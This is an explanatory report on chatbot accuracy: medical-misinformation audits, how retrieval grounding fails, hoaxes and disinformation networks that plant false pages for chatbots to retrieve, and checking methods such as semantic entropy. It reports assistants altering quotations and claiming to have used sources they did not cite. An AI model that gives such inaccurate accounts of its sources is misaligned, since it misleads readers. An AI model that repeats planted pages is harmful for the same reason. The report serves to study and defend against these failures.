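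An audit published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026 tested chatbots with misleading questions about health. Researchers put 50 questions each to Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok, covering cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance (BMJ Group, *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic*). According to Patient Safety Learning's *Generative artificial intelligence driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026), two experts in each field rated 49.6% of the 250 answers problematic, meaning that following the answer without professional advice could plausibly lead someone to ineffective treatment or harm. About 20% were highly problematic. The chatbots declined to answer only twice.

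The researchers wrote the prompts to push models towards misinformation, and they acknowledge that this may have overstated the problem, so the result does not mean that chatbots get half of all medical questions wrong. BMJ Group mentions no comparison with neutral versions of the same questions, which would be necessary to tell how many errors the misleading wording caused. The researchers also ran the tests in February 2025, so the models were already more than a year old when the audit appeared.

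Other studies have found lower rates, though with different questions and standards. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* cites a study of older models by Draelos and colleagues, in which 21.6% to 43.2% of answers to patients' requests for advice were problematic. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* is a small study of newer chatbots' answers about a single wrist injury. It found inaccurate or misleading statements in 8 of 44 answers. None of the eight came from ChatGPT 5.5, and none of the 44 met the study's criterion for potentially harmful advice.

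### The cost of being correctable

A model that ignored its context would resist every false passage, but no one could correct it or tell it about anything that happened after its training. In Lai and Huang's tests on 1,802 such events, models used true passages to answer correctly but also accepted many false ones. Without a passage, the models answered at most 10% of the questions correctly. With the basic prompt, GPT-5.1 answered 86.9% correctly when the passage was true and adopted 92.0% of the planted answers when it was false. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both figures were 71.6%.

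Warnings helped less with these newer events because the models knew little about them. On about half of the events, the warning that had worked well for older ones reduced how often o4-mini adopted false answers only from 82.3% to 75.2%. It also reduced the model's accuracy with true passages by 2.5 percentage points.

Even an ideal reasoner would face this problem. Suppose that a model's own answer is right with probability p and a supplied text is right with probability r, independently of each other. If they disagree and one of them is right, the probability that it is the text is

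r(1 − p) / [r(1 − p) + p(1 − r)]

| Reliability of the text | Model is right 90% of the time | Model is right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 99% |
| 90% | 50% | 90% |
| 60% | 14% | 60% |

The best policy is to follow whichever source is more reliable. A model's confidence may give a rough estimate of p, but the model often has little evidence for estimating r, because a false text can look just like a reliable one.

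Some tasks avoid the problem because they make clear which source the model should follow. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) asked models to write up data that sometimes contradicted known facts. The main automated judge rated the texts based on false data only 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale, though another judge found a difference three to four times as large. However, models do not always follow the input when they should. When Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to answer only from a passage, its accuracy was about 31 percentage points lower if the passage implausibly contradicted its beliefs than if the passage agreed with them.

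Developers can also train a model to trust one part of its input, as Sutradhar and Roger did with facts placed inside a tag. This works only if the developers control what goes into the tag. If a search engine fills it with web pages, the model will trust false pages too.

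## Does looking things up make answers more accurate?

Looking things up usually makes answers more accurate, especially about events after a model's training. Lai and Huang's models could answer almost no questions about such events without a supplied passage. But a model with a search engine can miss the right page, misread it or cite a page that doesn't support the answer.

### How retrieval grounding works

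Retrieval grounding is also known as retrieval-augmented generation, a name that Lewis and colleagues introduced in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). A basic system works as follows:

1. A program splits a collection of documents into short passages.
2. It builds an index of the passages. A keyword index records which words each passage contains. A dense index stores an embedding of each passage, a list of numbers from a neural network that gives similar numbers to texts with similar meanings.
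3. When someone asks a question, the program scores the passages against it and selects the best few.
4. It puts these passages into the model's context along with the question.
5. The model writes an answer, usually with links to the passages.

BM25, the standard keyword method, scores a passage higher if it shares words with the question, especially rare ones. A dense retriever compares embeddings, so it can match "heart attack" with "myocardial infarction". Neither method measures whether a passage is true.

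Current assistants can search several times and read whole pages before they answer. Companies publish few details, but in *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) describe a program of this kind that they built to check other models' claims. A language model writes a query, gets five results, and typically opens up to two web pages and one PDF. It then decides whether it has enough evidence or should search again with a better query, up to five searches in total. Opening the pages matters because a search engine's short excerpts can leave out the table or footnote that contains the answer.

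### The same model with and without search

Fan and colleagues also compared the same model with and without search. They prepared 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and had another model ask follow-up questions. The tested models had to cite sources for their factual claims, and a claim counted as a hallucination if its source didn't exist or didn't support it. For programming, the researchers looked for invented software packages and functions instead. Claude Opus 4.5 had a hallucination rate of about 60% without search and about 30% with it. GPT-5.2's rate with search was also about 30%.

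A model without search has to cite from memory, so it can state a true fact and still fail because it gets the reference wrong. The 60% is therefore not the share of claims that were false, and some of the improvement may be in the references rather than the facts. The questions were deliberately hard, and both companies have since released newer models.

Search helps most clearly with short questions that have one answer. On the SimpleQA benchmark, Fan and colleagues cite an accuracy of 90% for GPT-4o Search Preview and 95.1% for GPT-5 with search. About 3% of the benchmark's answers are probably wrong, so there is little room for improvement. The best model without search scored far lower on SimpleQA Verified when that version launched, though the questions and the measure were different.

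*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) tested how well models could find and correct hallucinations in text. Web search improved the average results of five Qwen3 models. Weak models gained more than strong ones, which gained little, but weak models with search could still do worse than the best models without it. A weak model has more gaps in its knowledge for search to fill, but it is worse at picking out the useful parts of a page.

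### Finding the passage and reading it

Suppose that a system finds the right passage for 90% of questions and that the model reads it correctly 95% of the time. The share of questions it answers correctly from the passage is

0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855

or 85.5%. For the 10% of questions where the search fails, the model can fall back on what it learned in training. If it would be right with probability m from memory, its overall accuracy is 0.855 + 0.10m.

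| Accuracy from memory alone | With search, no fallback | With search and fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 85.5% | 89.5% |
| 80% | 85.5% | 93.5% |
| 98% | 85.5% | 95.3% |

In the last row, search lowers accuracy because the model relies on a page it sometimes misreads instead of its nearly perfect memory. With these numbers, search helps only if accuracy from memory is below 95%, the chance of reading the passage correctly. The fallback is probably less useful in practice than in the table, because obscure facts are hard both to find and to remember.

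A second search could help too. If it also had a 90% chance of success, independent of the first, the system would find the passage 99% of the time and answer 94% of questions correctly before any fallback. But searches often fail for the same reason, and more searching can't help if the passage doesn't exist.

The calculation also assumes that the passage is correct, and it ignores whether the citation supports the answer. Both can fail as well.

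### Missing the right passage

ChatEurope, a chatbot run by a group of European media organizations, answers only from a collection of its partners' articles. After 16 months and nearly 89,700 messages, ChatEurope (2026) reported that this approach works as long as the articles can answer the question. Many users wanted advice about their own situation, which news articles can't provide. Questions that didn't specify a period were also more likely to retrieve articles from the wrong period.

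How often a search misses relevant information depends heavily on the collection and the question. *Coverage Under Contradiction* (Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested three retrievers on questions that need many facts for a complete answer. Its figures imply that the top 20 documents originally lacked very roughly a fifth to a third of those facts.

In law, a passage can closely match a question but come from the wrong court or period. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues asked the legal research tool Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten. The tool presented a real opinion by a different judge as Wilgarten's, probably because the plaintiff was called William Luther.

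### Pages that are wrong or out of date

Even a relevant passage may be wrong or outdated. In another answer about abortion law, Lexis+ AI cited a real case that was still valid, but relied on that case's description of an earlier decision, *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022.

In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, journalists examined answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Copilot relied on a BBC article from 2006 when it said that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. Gemini used a satirical radio segment as evidence that Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute.

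The journalists found significant accuracy problems in 20% of answers. This figure covers outdated pages, misread pages and other factual errors, so it doesn't give a separate rate for bad sources. It can also be hard to tell whether an outdated answer came from an old page or from the model's training. In May 2025, Copilot named Francis as the current pope and stated in the same answer that he had died in April.

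These pages misled the assistants by accident, but someone can also publish a false page in order to mislead them.

### Misreading a page

Direct quotes are a fairly clean measure of misreading, because anyone can compare them with the source. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quote, 12% had significant problems with the quote's accuracy. The rate was 4% for Copilot and 20% for Gemini. Perplexity, for example, changed a union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" but kept the quotation marks. Other quotes appeared to be entirely made up.

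A model can also draw the wrong conclusion from a search. Perplexity found nothing about Musk's gesture on a Georgian broadcaster's website and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not given a Nazi salute.

A model occasionally ignores a correct passage, as Wu and colleagues' tests of GPT-4o showed. It can also leave out important parts of a passage. ChatEurope's team first used the fastest language model available, but its answers omitted details from the articles. A slower, more capable model did noticeably better.

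### Citations that don't support the answer

Magesh and colleagues distinguish answers with no citation from misgrounded ones, which cite a source that doesn't support them. A misgrounded answer can be correct, but its citation wrongly suggests that the source confirms it. Magesh and colleagues consider these errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot. A reader can discover that a case is invented by searching for it, but has to read and understand the source to catch a misgrounded citation.

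A model can cite a real paper correctly and still misstate its contents. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a model wrote that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge and cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA. According to that paper, the answers should not change over time. Such errors remained common even when models could search.

In the study by the EBU and BBC, 31% of answers had significant sourcing problems. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall rate would be about 18%. These figures also include answers with no sources, and 42% of Gemini's answers had no link to a specific page. The rate of citations that fail to support a sentence must therefore be lower, at least for Gemini.

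The prompts may have contributed to the problem by asking the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's reports where possible. Gemini often claimed to have done so without linking to any. Few readers would notice a bad citation. In a survey described in The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, only 4% of respondents said they always or often click through from chatbots to the original sources.

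### Legal research tools

Companies that sell legal research tools have made strong claims for retrieval. LexisNexis, for example, promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh and colleagues tested such claims with 202 questions, which they registered in advance so that they could not choose questions based on the results. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a factual error or cited a source that didn't support it. They counted refusals and correct answers without proper citations as incomplete.

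Testing of Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI finished in April 2024, and a version of the paper dated June 2024 added Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Some figures in the table are calculated from the others, since the three categories add up to 100%.

| Tool | Accurate | Hallucination | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | about 17% | about 18% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | about 33% | about 25% |
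| Ask Practical Law AI | less than 23% | about 17% | more than 60% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had similar hallucination rates, but Ask Practical Law AI gave far fewer accurate answers. Lexis+ AI hallucinated in about one in five of its complete answers, and Ask Practical Law AI did so in more than two in five.

All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did when it had no access to documents. This suggests that retrieval helped, but the tests didn't compare the same model with and without search. Westlaw's tool appeared to use GPT-4, but the companies disclosed little about how their systems worked. LexisNexis released a second version after the tests, and the results don't show how any of these tools perform in 2026.

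LexisNexis's promise was true only in the sense that the links led to real documents, which would also be true of the answer about the fictional judge.

### News answers

For the EBU and BBC study, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked 30 common questions in 14 languages. They collected the answers in late May and early June 2025 from the free versions of the four assistants, with ChatGPT running GPT-4o and Gemini running Gemini 2.5 Flash. Of the 2,709 answers that journalists rated, 45% had at least one significant problem. That figure includes poor sourcing, missing context and opinions presented as facts, as well as false statements, so it isn't the share of answers that were false.

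The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, a total that includes extra questions some broadcasters added. Refusals may have been rare because a search nearly always returns something, even if it doesn't answer the question. The study didn't compare these answers with answers given without search, so it can't show whether search made them better or worse.

An earlier BBC study used answers from December 2024. In the BBC's own ratings, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in that study to 37% in the later one, and the share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. The earlier study used paid versions of some assistants and the later one used free versions, so the comparison may understate the improvement.

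No repeat of the study seems to have appeared in 2026. The EBU was still citing the 2025 figures in July, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact ran a different test on newer chatbots. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, it asked several chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, but some presented old information as current or changed from day to day. The test began in mid-July 2026 and covered Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, according to TRT Haber's Turkish news report *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*. On September 15, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as British prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July.

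One error came from combining correct numbers. When asked how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026, Gemini took the total up to August 1 and subtracted the arrivals in July:

14,526 − 2,316 = 12,210

The subtraction is correct, but the result still includes the people who arrived on August 1, so the answer is wrong even if every page is accurate.

### When documents contradict one another

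Abrishamchian and colleagues studied what retrievers do when a collection contains documents that contradict one another. They started with 284 topics from an existing benchmark, which lists the facts that a complete answer to each should include and the documents that support them. They then created the contradictions in three steps:

1. A language model wrote a contradictory version of each fact.
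2. It found the words in a supporting document that stated the original fact.
3. It rewrote only those words so that the document supported the contradictory version.

One edit changed a sentence saying that a child's white blood cell count will return to normal into one saying that it often remains elevated. The editing process produced 63,372 pairs of original and edited documents.

A second language model classified 78% of the pairs as meeting all the main criteria. Two people checked a sample of 120 pairs. One judged that 88% of the edited documents no longer supported the original fact, but the other judged that only 58% did not. Some of the supposed contradictions are therefore probably incomplete.

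The researchers added the edited documents to the collection and tested BM25 and two dense retrievers, Qwen3 and Jina. The share of facts covered by the top 20 documents fell by an average of 14.5 percentage points for BM25 and about 18 for the dense retrievers. Some decline was to be expected, because 20 documents now had to cover both the original facts and their contradictions. The dense retrievers had also covered more facts at the start, so the relative declines were similar, at 21% to 24%.

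The retrievers differed more when the researchers compared the scores of the two documents in each pair. The table shows how often each retriever scored the original higher, where 50% means no preference.

| Retriever | Less than 2% of the text changed | All pairs |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 83.9% | 68.8% |
| Qwen3 | 58.1% | 56.0% |
| Jina | 56.3% | 52.2% |

The dense retrievers hardly distinguished a document from one that contradicted it, since both were about the same subject. BM25 distinguished them better, but it only counts words and can't detect contradictions. The edits that created the contradictions may have removed a word that appeared in the question or made the document slightly longer, either of which can lower its BM25 score.

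Preferring the original isn't necessarily desirable either. If a collection contains good evidence for both sides, a retriever should return both so that the model can report the disagreement. The benchmark measures only which documents the retrievers select, not what a model would write after reading them. The researchers also assumed, without checking, that the edited claims contradicted what the retrievers had learned in training.

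## What happens when the pages a system looks up are false?

If a chatbot searches the web, someone who wants to put a falsehood into its answers may need only a single page, and doesn't have to wait for a company to train a new model.

### The hot-dog champion

In February 2026, the BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain posted an article on his own website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". It ranked him first, citing a South Dakota championship that never took place. The other reporters on the list were either invented or had agreed to the joke. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), the article took 20 minutes to write. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini and AI Overviews were repeating the ranking as fact, but Claude was not.

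This falsehood almost certainly came through search, because companies take far longer than a day to train and release a model. Germain also invented traffic police famous for Hula-Hooping. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the host searched for them during the interview, and Google's AI Overview described the routines of a Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland, who doesn't exist.

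Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then tried to take the title with an article about a later contest in Paris, but the chatbot kept naming Germain. He guesses that his claim had more support by then, since several blogs had repeated it, as had his own BBC article, which said it was false. If he is right, even a correction can make a false claim more prominent.

Companies use the same trick to sell things. Germain cites a study in which ChatGPT was asked for the best product of some kind. About 44% of the time, it cited a list in which a company had ranked itself first.

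On May 15, 2026, Google reworded its spam policy to say that spam includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search." Sites that do this may rank lower or disappear from the results. According to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026), the change added no new rules, and Google said its purpose was to make clear that the existing ones covered AI answers. The policy targets deceptive techniques, such as hidden text and mass-produced pages, so a false article that uses none of them is harder to catch.

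### A disease that nobody has

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by blue light from screens. She described it in two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. *Nature* reported the experiment in April 2026.

She filled the papers with clues that they were fake. The suffix "-mania" belongs to psychiatry, so no real eye condition would have it. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, roughly means "lying loser", and he worked at Asteria Horizon University in Nova City, California, neither of which exists. According to Hindustan Times' *Scientifically Speaking*, the papers thanked a professor at Starfleet Academy and credited the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for funding. At least one included the sentence "This entire paper is made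 up", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

In April 2024, Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Gemini said that blue light caused it, and Perplexity said that it affected one person in 90,000. Chatbots also mentioned it to some users who hadn't asked about it. In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says that when she described her symptoms, the chatbot first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania only after she ruled those out and mentioned screens.

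The early answers probably came through search, because companies had little or no time to train a model on the blog posts or the preprints. The blog posts appeared in March 2024, and Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed* dates the first preprint to April 26. aicentral's *Bixonimania* states that AI training pipelines ingested the papers. This could be true of later models, and Osmanovic Thunström mentions both training data and live internet access. Asking the same models with search switched off would have helped separate the two, but she doesn't report doing this.

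About a month after *Nature*'s report, ChatGPT told a Hindustan Times columnist that it didn't recognize bixonimania as a standard medical term. A search at that point should have found the report, so the answer probably came from the model's weights. If so, that model had not learned the hoax in training, or not well enough to repeat it.

Human researchers made the same mistake in a peer-reviewed paper in the journal *Cureus*, which cited one of the preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. The journal retracted the paper on March 30, 2026, after *Nature* contacted it. Osmanovic Thunström suspects researchers used AI tools to collect references and never read them. She also says the citation made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real, though she gives no measurements.

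It is unclear why the chatbots ignored the warnings. The search engine's excerpts may have left out the sentence saying the paper was made up. If a later model trained on the papers, that sentence might not have helped much either, since Slocum and colleagues found that warnings in training documents often fail.

### Before and after a correction

A published correction gives a search engine something better to find. Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake images and false claims that were circulating online, both before and after it had written about them. The tests began in February 2026, and Full Fact recorded 39 major errors in five months. For some claims, it listed errors from both stages:

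| False claim | Models wrong before the article | Models wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| An AI-generated image of Earth from the Artemis II mission is real | ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| A fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant is real | ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok |
| A video of a September 2025 march shows one from May 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
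| An AI-generated video of a cost-of-living protest is real | Grok | Grok |

The lists became shorter, which may mean that some models found the corrections. Chatbots can give different answers to the same question on different days, so part of the change could be due to chance. It is also not possible to calculate an error rate from a list of errors alone.

For most of these errors, we cannot tell whether the falsehood came from training or search. Many of the images showed events from 2026, which makes training a less likely source. One Gemini answer linked to fake news articles, so search was involved in that case. But a model that calls a fake photograph real may simply have misjudged the picture. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite mistake, saying that real footage of a 2020 market fire was AI-generated.

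Chatbots did better on established subjects. When Full Fact asked them its 22 daily questions, on subjects including voter ID and support for asylum seekers, none repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive topics. Many reliable pages cover these subjects, whereas a fake picture may circulate for days before anyone checks it.

### The Pravda network

Debate over how much planted pages matter has centered on the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in many languages. The sites have few human readers, so some researchers suspect their real purpose is to influence AI systems.

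NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites, tested this in an audit published in March 2025. It asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread, presenting each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33% of the 450 answers.

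Maxim Alyukov and colleagues disagreed in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). They asked four chatbots 13 questions, and only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation.

| | NewsGuard, March 2025 | Alyukov and colleagues, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 claims, each in three forms | 13 |
| Answers that repeated a false claim | 33% | 5% |
| Answers that cited the network's sites | about 12% | 8% |

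The two studies differ much less on how often chatbots cited the network than on how often they repeated false claims. The wording of the questions probably explains part of the gap in repeated claims. Two-thirds of NewsGuard's prompts assumed the falsehood or asked for help spreading it, so its 33% figure doesn't show how often chatbots repeat false claims in answer to neutral questions. The smaller study asked only 13 questions, which can easily miss the subjects on which chatbots do worst.

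Other sites also publish these claims, so a chatbot can repeat one without getting it from the Pravda network. A link to a Pravda site shows that the chatbot used search. Without a link, neither study can establish whether the claim came from the network, another site or training.

Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids, subjects on which so little reliable material exists that a chatbot's search may find only false pages. Germain's contest was an extreme example. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* notes that Google's record of searches for the topic was a flat line, which made it easy to dominate. Bixonimania was also a data void, because nobody else had written about it.

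Data voids can still involve manipulation, because someone can look for one and fill it on purpose, as Germain did. But the remedy depends on the explanation. Search companies would need to block the network's sites if its volume were overwhelming good sources. If the problem is a lack of good sources, blocking one network leaves the gap open for the next, so someone has to publish reliable pages on neglected subjects.

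NewsGuard also runs a broader audit of false claims in the news, which doesn't isolate the Pravda network. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten leading AI tools repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of questions that they declined fell from 31% to zero. Among the questions they actually answered, the share of false answers therefore rose from

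18 / (100 − 31) ≈ 26%

to 35%, which is a smaller increase than the headline suggests. The share of answers that correctly rejected the false claim also rose, from 51% to 65%.

The averages combine very different rates for individual chatbots. The Decoder lists rates from 10% for Claude and 17% for Gemini to 40% for ChatGPT, 47% for Perplexity and 57% for Inflection's model. These figures are consistent with a sample of 30 answers per chatbot, in which one answer changes the rate by more than three percentage points. The companies have since replaced many of these models.

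NewsGuard attributes the increase to live web search, since chatbots that once declined to discuss recent news now look it up and sometimes find planted pages. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* describes this as a change in how the tools "are trained", although it then describes search. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells its ratings to AI companies, but that doesn't make its figures wrong.

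### Five copies of one page

Pages that copy a false claim make it look more convincing without adding any support, as in the earlier example with two sources. When many pages copy it, the claim looks much better supported than it is.

Suppose that a claim starts with odds of 1 to 99, or a probability of 1%, and that a source is three times as likely to make the claim if it is true as if it is false. Each independent source then multiplies the odds by 3. After k of them, the odds are

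(1/99) × 3ᵏ

| Independent sources | Odds | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 99 | 3% |
| 2 | 9 to 99 | 8% |
| 3 | 27 to 99 | 21% |
| 4 | 81 to 99 | 45% |
| 5 | 243 to 99 | 71% |

Now suppose one source makes the claim and four others copy it. A site that copies everything would have repeated the claim whether it was true or false, so each copy leaves the odds unchanged. The five pages together put the probability at about 3%. A reader who treated them as independent would put it at 71%.

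Sometimes even the first page to make a claim provides no evidence for it. Germain set out to publish a false ranking, so his article made it no more likely that he could eat many hot dogs. The multiplier is therefore 1, and the claim's probability stays at 1% however many sites repeat it.

Copies are hard to recognize because they can appear under different names, in different words and in different languages. Bixonimania eventually appeared in blog posts, preprints and a journal article, which looked like separate sources but all led back to one person. Retrieval can make the problem worse because copies have similar content. If one matches a question well, the others usually do too, so copies can make up most of the few pages that fit in a model's context.

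Producing this appearance of agreement has become easy. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (2026) describes a site that an advertising firm built with Israeli government money, under the name of a supposed American think tank. The site published about a hundred reports in nine days, totaling more than half a million words. *The Guardian* reported that the aim was to prime chatbots to make pro-Israel arguments. This reporting does not establish whether any chatbot's answers changed.

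### How models choose between pages

A model that ignored weak or copied pages would be hard to fool this way. The models that Schuster and colleagues tested preferred credible sources, but repetition could override that preference. In terms of the calculation above, they treated repetition as new evidence.

Alexander Wan, Eric Wallace and Dan Klein studied which features of a web page influence a model's answer in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024). They gave models pages that argued for each side of disputed questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer, and checked which side the answers supported. The answers tended to agree with pages that closely matched the question. Features that people look for, such as scientific references and a neutral tone, had little effect.

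These models were from 2024, and newer ones may judge pages better. But the result fits Germain's experiment, because the title of his article was almost word for word the question he later asked. Claude didn't repeat his claim, which suggests that systems differ in the pages they retrieve or in how they use them.

### Source ratings and independent confirmation

One defense is to rate publishers in advance and have the search skip low-rated ones or rank them lower. This should work well against the Pravda network's known sites, though its operators can register new ones. It would have helped less with Germain's small personal website, which probably had no rating, or with the false papers about bixonimania, which were posted on an ordinary preprint server before a peer-reviewed journal cited one of them.

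A stricter version lets the model search only a collection that people have already checked. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that models did poorly when researchers asked them to judge the truth of claims from memory. Extra reasoning and web search were not enough to fix this, but curated evidence helped considerably. Such a collection can't cover everything, though. For example, it won't include a fake picture that appeared this morning.

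Another defense is to require independent confirmation. The system would count origins rather than pages, by checking whether several pages share wording, cite the same source or belong to the same owner. Google already treats some of these practices as spam, including articles copied with a few synonyms and groups of sites that hide mass-produced content. Tracing origins is much harder when a copy has been thoroughly rewritten or doesn't name its source.

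The rule would also block many true statements. A local restaurant's opening hours may appear only on its own website, and a newspaper's exclusive has one source on the day it comes out. Instead of rejecting such claims, a system can name the source in the sentence. "Thomas Germain's website ranks him first" would have been true, and readers would have known who was making the claim.

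## Can a separate checking step catch the errors?

A program that checks a model's answers adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the model, just as extra copies of one page add little support for a claim. A checker can compare an answer with the model's other answers and beliefs, with outside documents, or with exact rules, and each comparison misses different errors.

### What gets past a checker

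Suppose that a model writes 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false. A checker catches 80% of the false claims but also rejects 5% of the true ones. It accepts 20 false claims and 855 true ones, so the false share of what it accepts is

20 / (20 + 855) ≈ 2.3%

A checker that shares many of the model's errors might catch only 20% of the false claims.

| False claims caught | False claims accepted | True claims accepted | False share of accepted claims | True share of rejected claims |
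|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 855 | 2.3% | 36% |
| 20% | 80 | 855 | 8.6% | 69% |

The weaker checker barely improves on the original 10%, and most of the claims it rejects are true.

A second checker helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it also catches 80% of false claims, independently of the first, it misses four of the 20 that the first checker missed, and the false share falls to about 0.5%. If it misses the same 20, the share stays at about 2.3%.

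### Asking the same question again

When DeepSeek-V3 didn't know Adam Kalai's birthday, it gave a different date each time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this kind of disagreement into a warning. In its simplest form, the method works as follows:

1. Ask the model the same question several times (ten in the main experiments), letting it choose at random among likely words.
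2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which another language model can judge.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, H = −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of answers in each group.
4. Treat a high entropy as a sign that the model is making the answer up.

Grouping by meaning matters because a model can word one answer in many ways. The table compares entropy over wordings with entropy over meanings for three invented sets of ten answers. Sotorasib is a cancer drug that targets KRAS G12C.

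| Ten answers | Entropy over wordings | Entropy over meanings |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" (4), "It's Paris" (3), "France's capital Paris" (3) | 1.09 | 0 |
| "KRAS G12C" (6), "KRAS G12D" (4) | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| The same common myth (10) | 0 | 0 |

Entropy over wordings makes the answer about Paris look less certain than the one about the drug, while entropy over meanings gets this right.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets. On average, a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right one 79% of the time, compared with 69% for a measure based on wordings. The grouping sometimes raises false alarms. For example, it treated "1 October 1998" and "1998" as different answers to a question about when a television service began.

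The last row of the table shows a more serious problem. If a model has learned a myth and repeats it every time, its semantic entropy is zero. Farquhar and colleagues say their method isn't meant to catch such errors.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, asked models each question 15 more times and called an error self-consistent if every answer had the same wrong meaning. Semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning, scored a self-consistent error higher than a right answer only 36 to 54% of the time, about as well as guessing, compared with 82 to 92% for other errors. Some of this gap follows from the definition, since self-consistent errors don't vary in meaning.

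More worryingly, larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer errors that varied between attempts on a set of science questions, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Improving a model may therefore remove the errors that this check can catch and leave the others. Truth probes trained on the models' activations also did worse on self-consistent errors, though still better than semantic entropy.

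A second model can help catch errors. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Adding a probe that read a second model's activations raised the chance of rating a self-consistent error as more likely to be wrong than a right answer, from 75–86% to 81–93%. But the 9.6% comes from one pair of models, and two models trained on the same widespread myth would presumably both repeat it.

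### Checking beliefs against each other

A model may repeat a false statement every time and still reject what follows from it. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, used such conflicts to correct a model. Their method starts from a statement, which the model can write itself:

1. The model writes further statements that follow from the first one or contradict it.
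2. It estimates the probability that each statement is true.
3. A program finds the most probable way to mark the statements true or false without breaking any of these connections.
4. Fine-tuning trains the model on the result.

Suppose that the model gives a probability of 0.6 to "Country music originated in the United Kingdom". It gives 0.2 to "The UK is famous for country music", which it treats as a consequence, and 0.9 to "Country music originated in the American South", which contradicts the first statement. If the first statement is true, the second must be true and the third false, so the combination scores

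0.6 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.012

If the first is false, the best combination scores

0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.288

The program therefore marks the British origin as false, although the model alone considered it more likely true than not.

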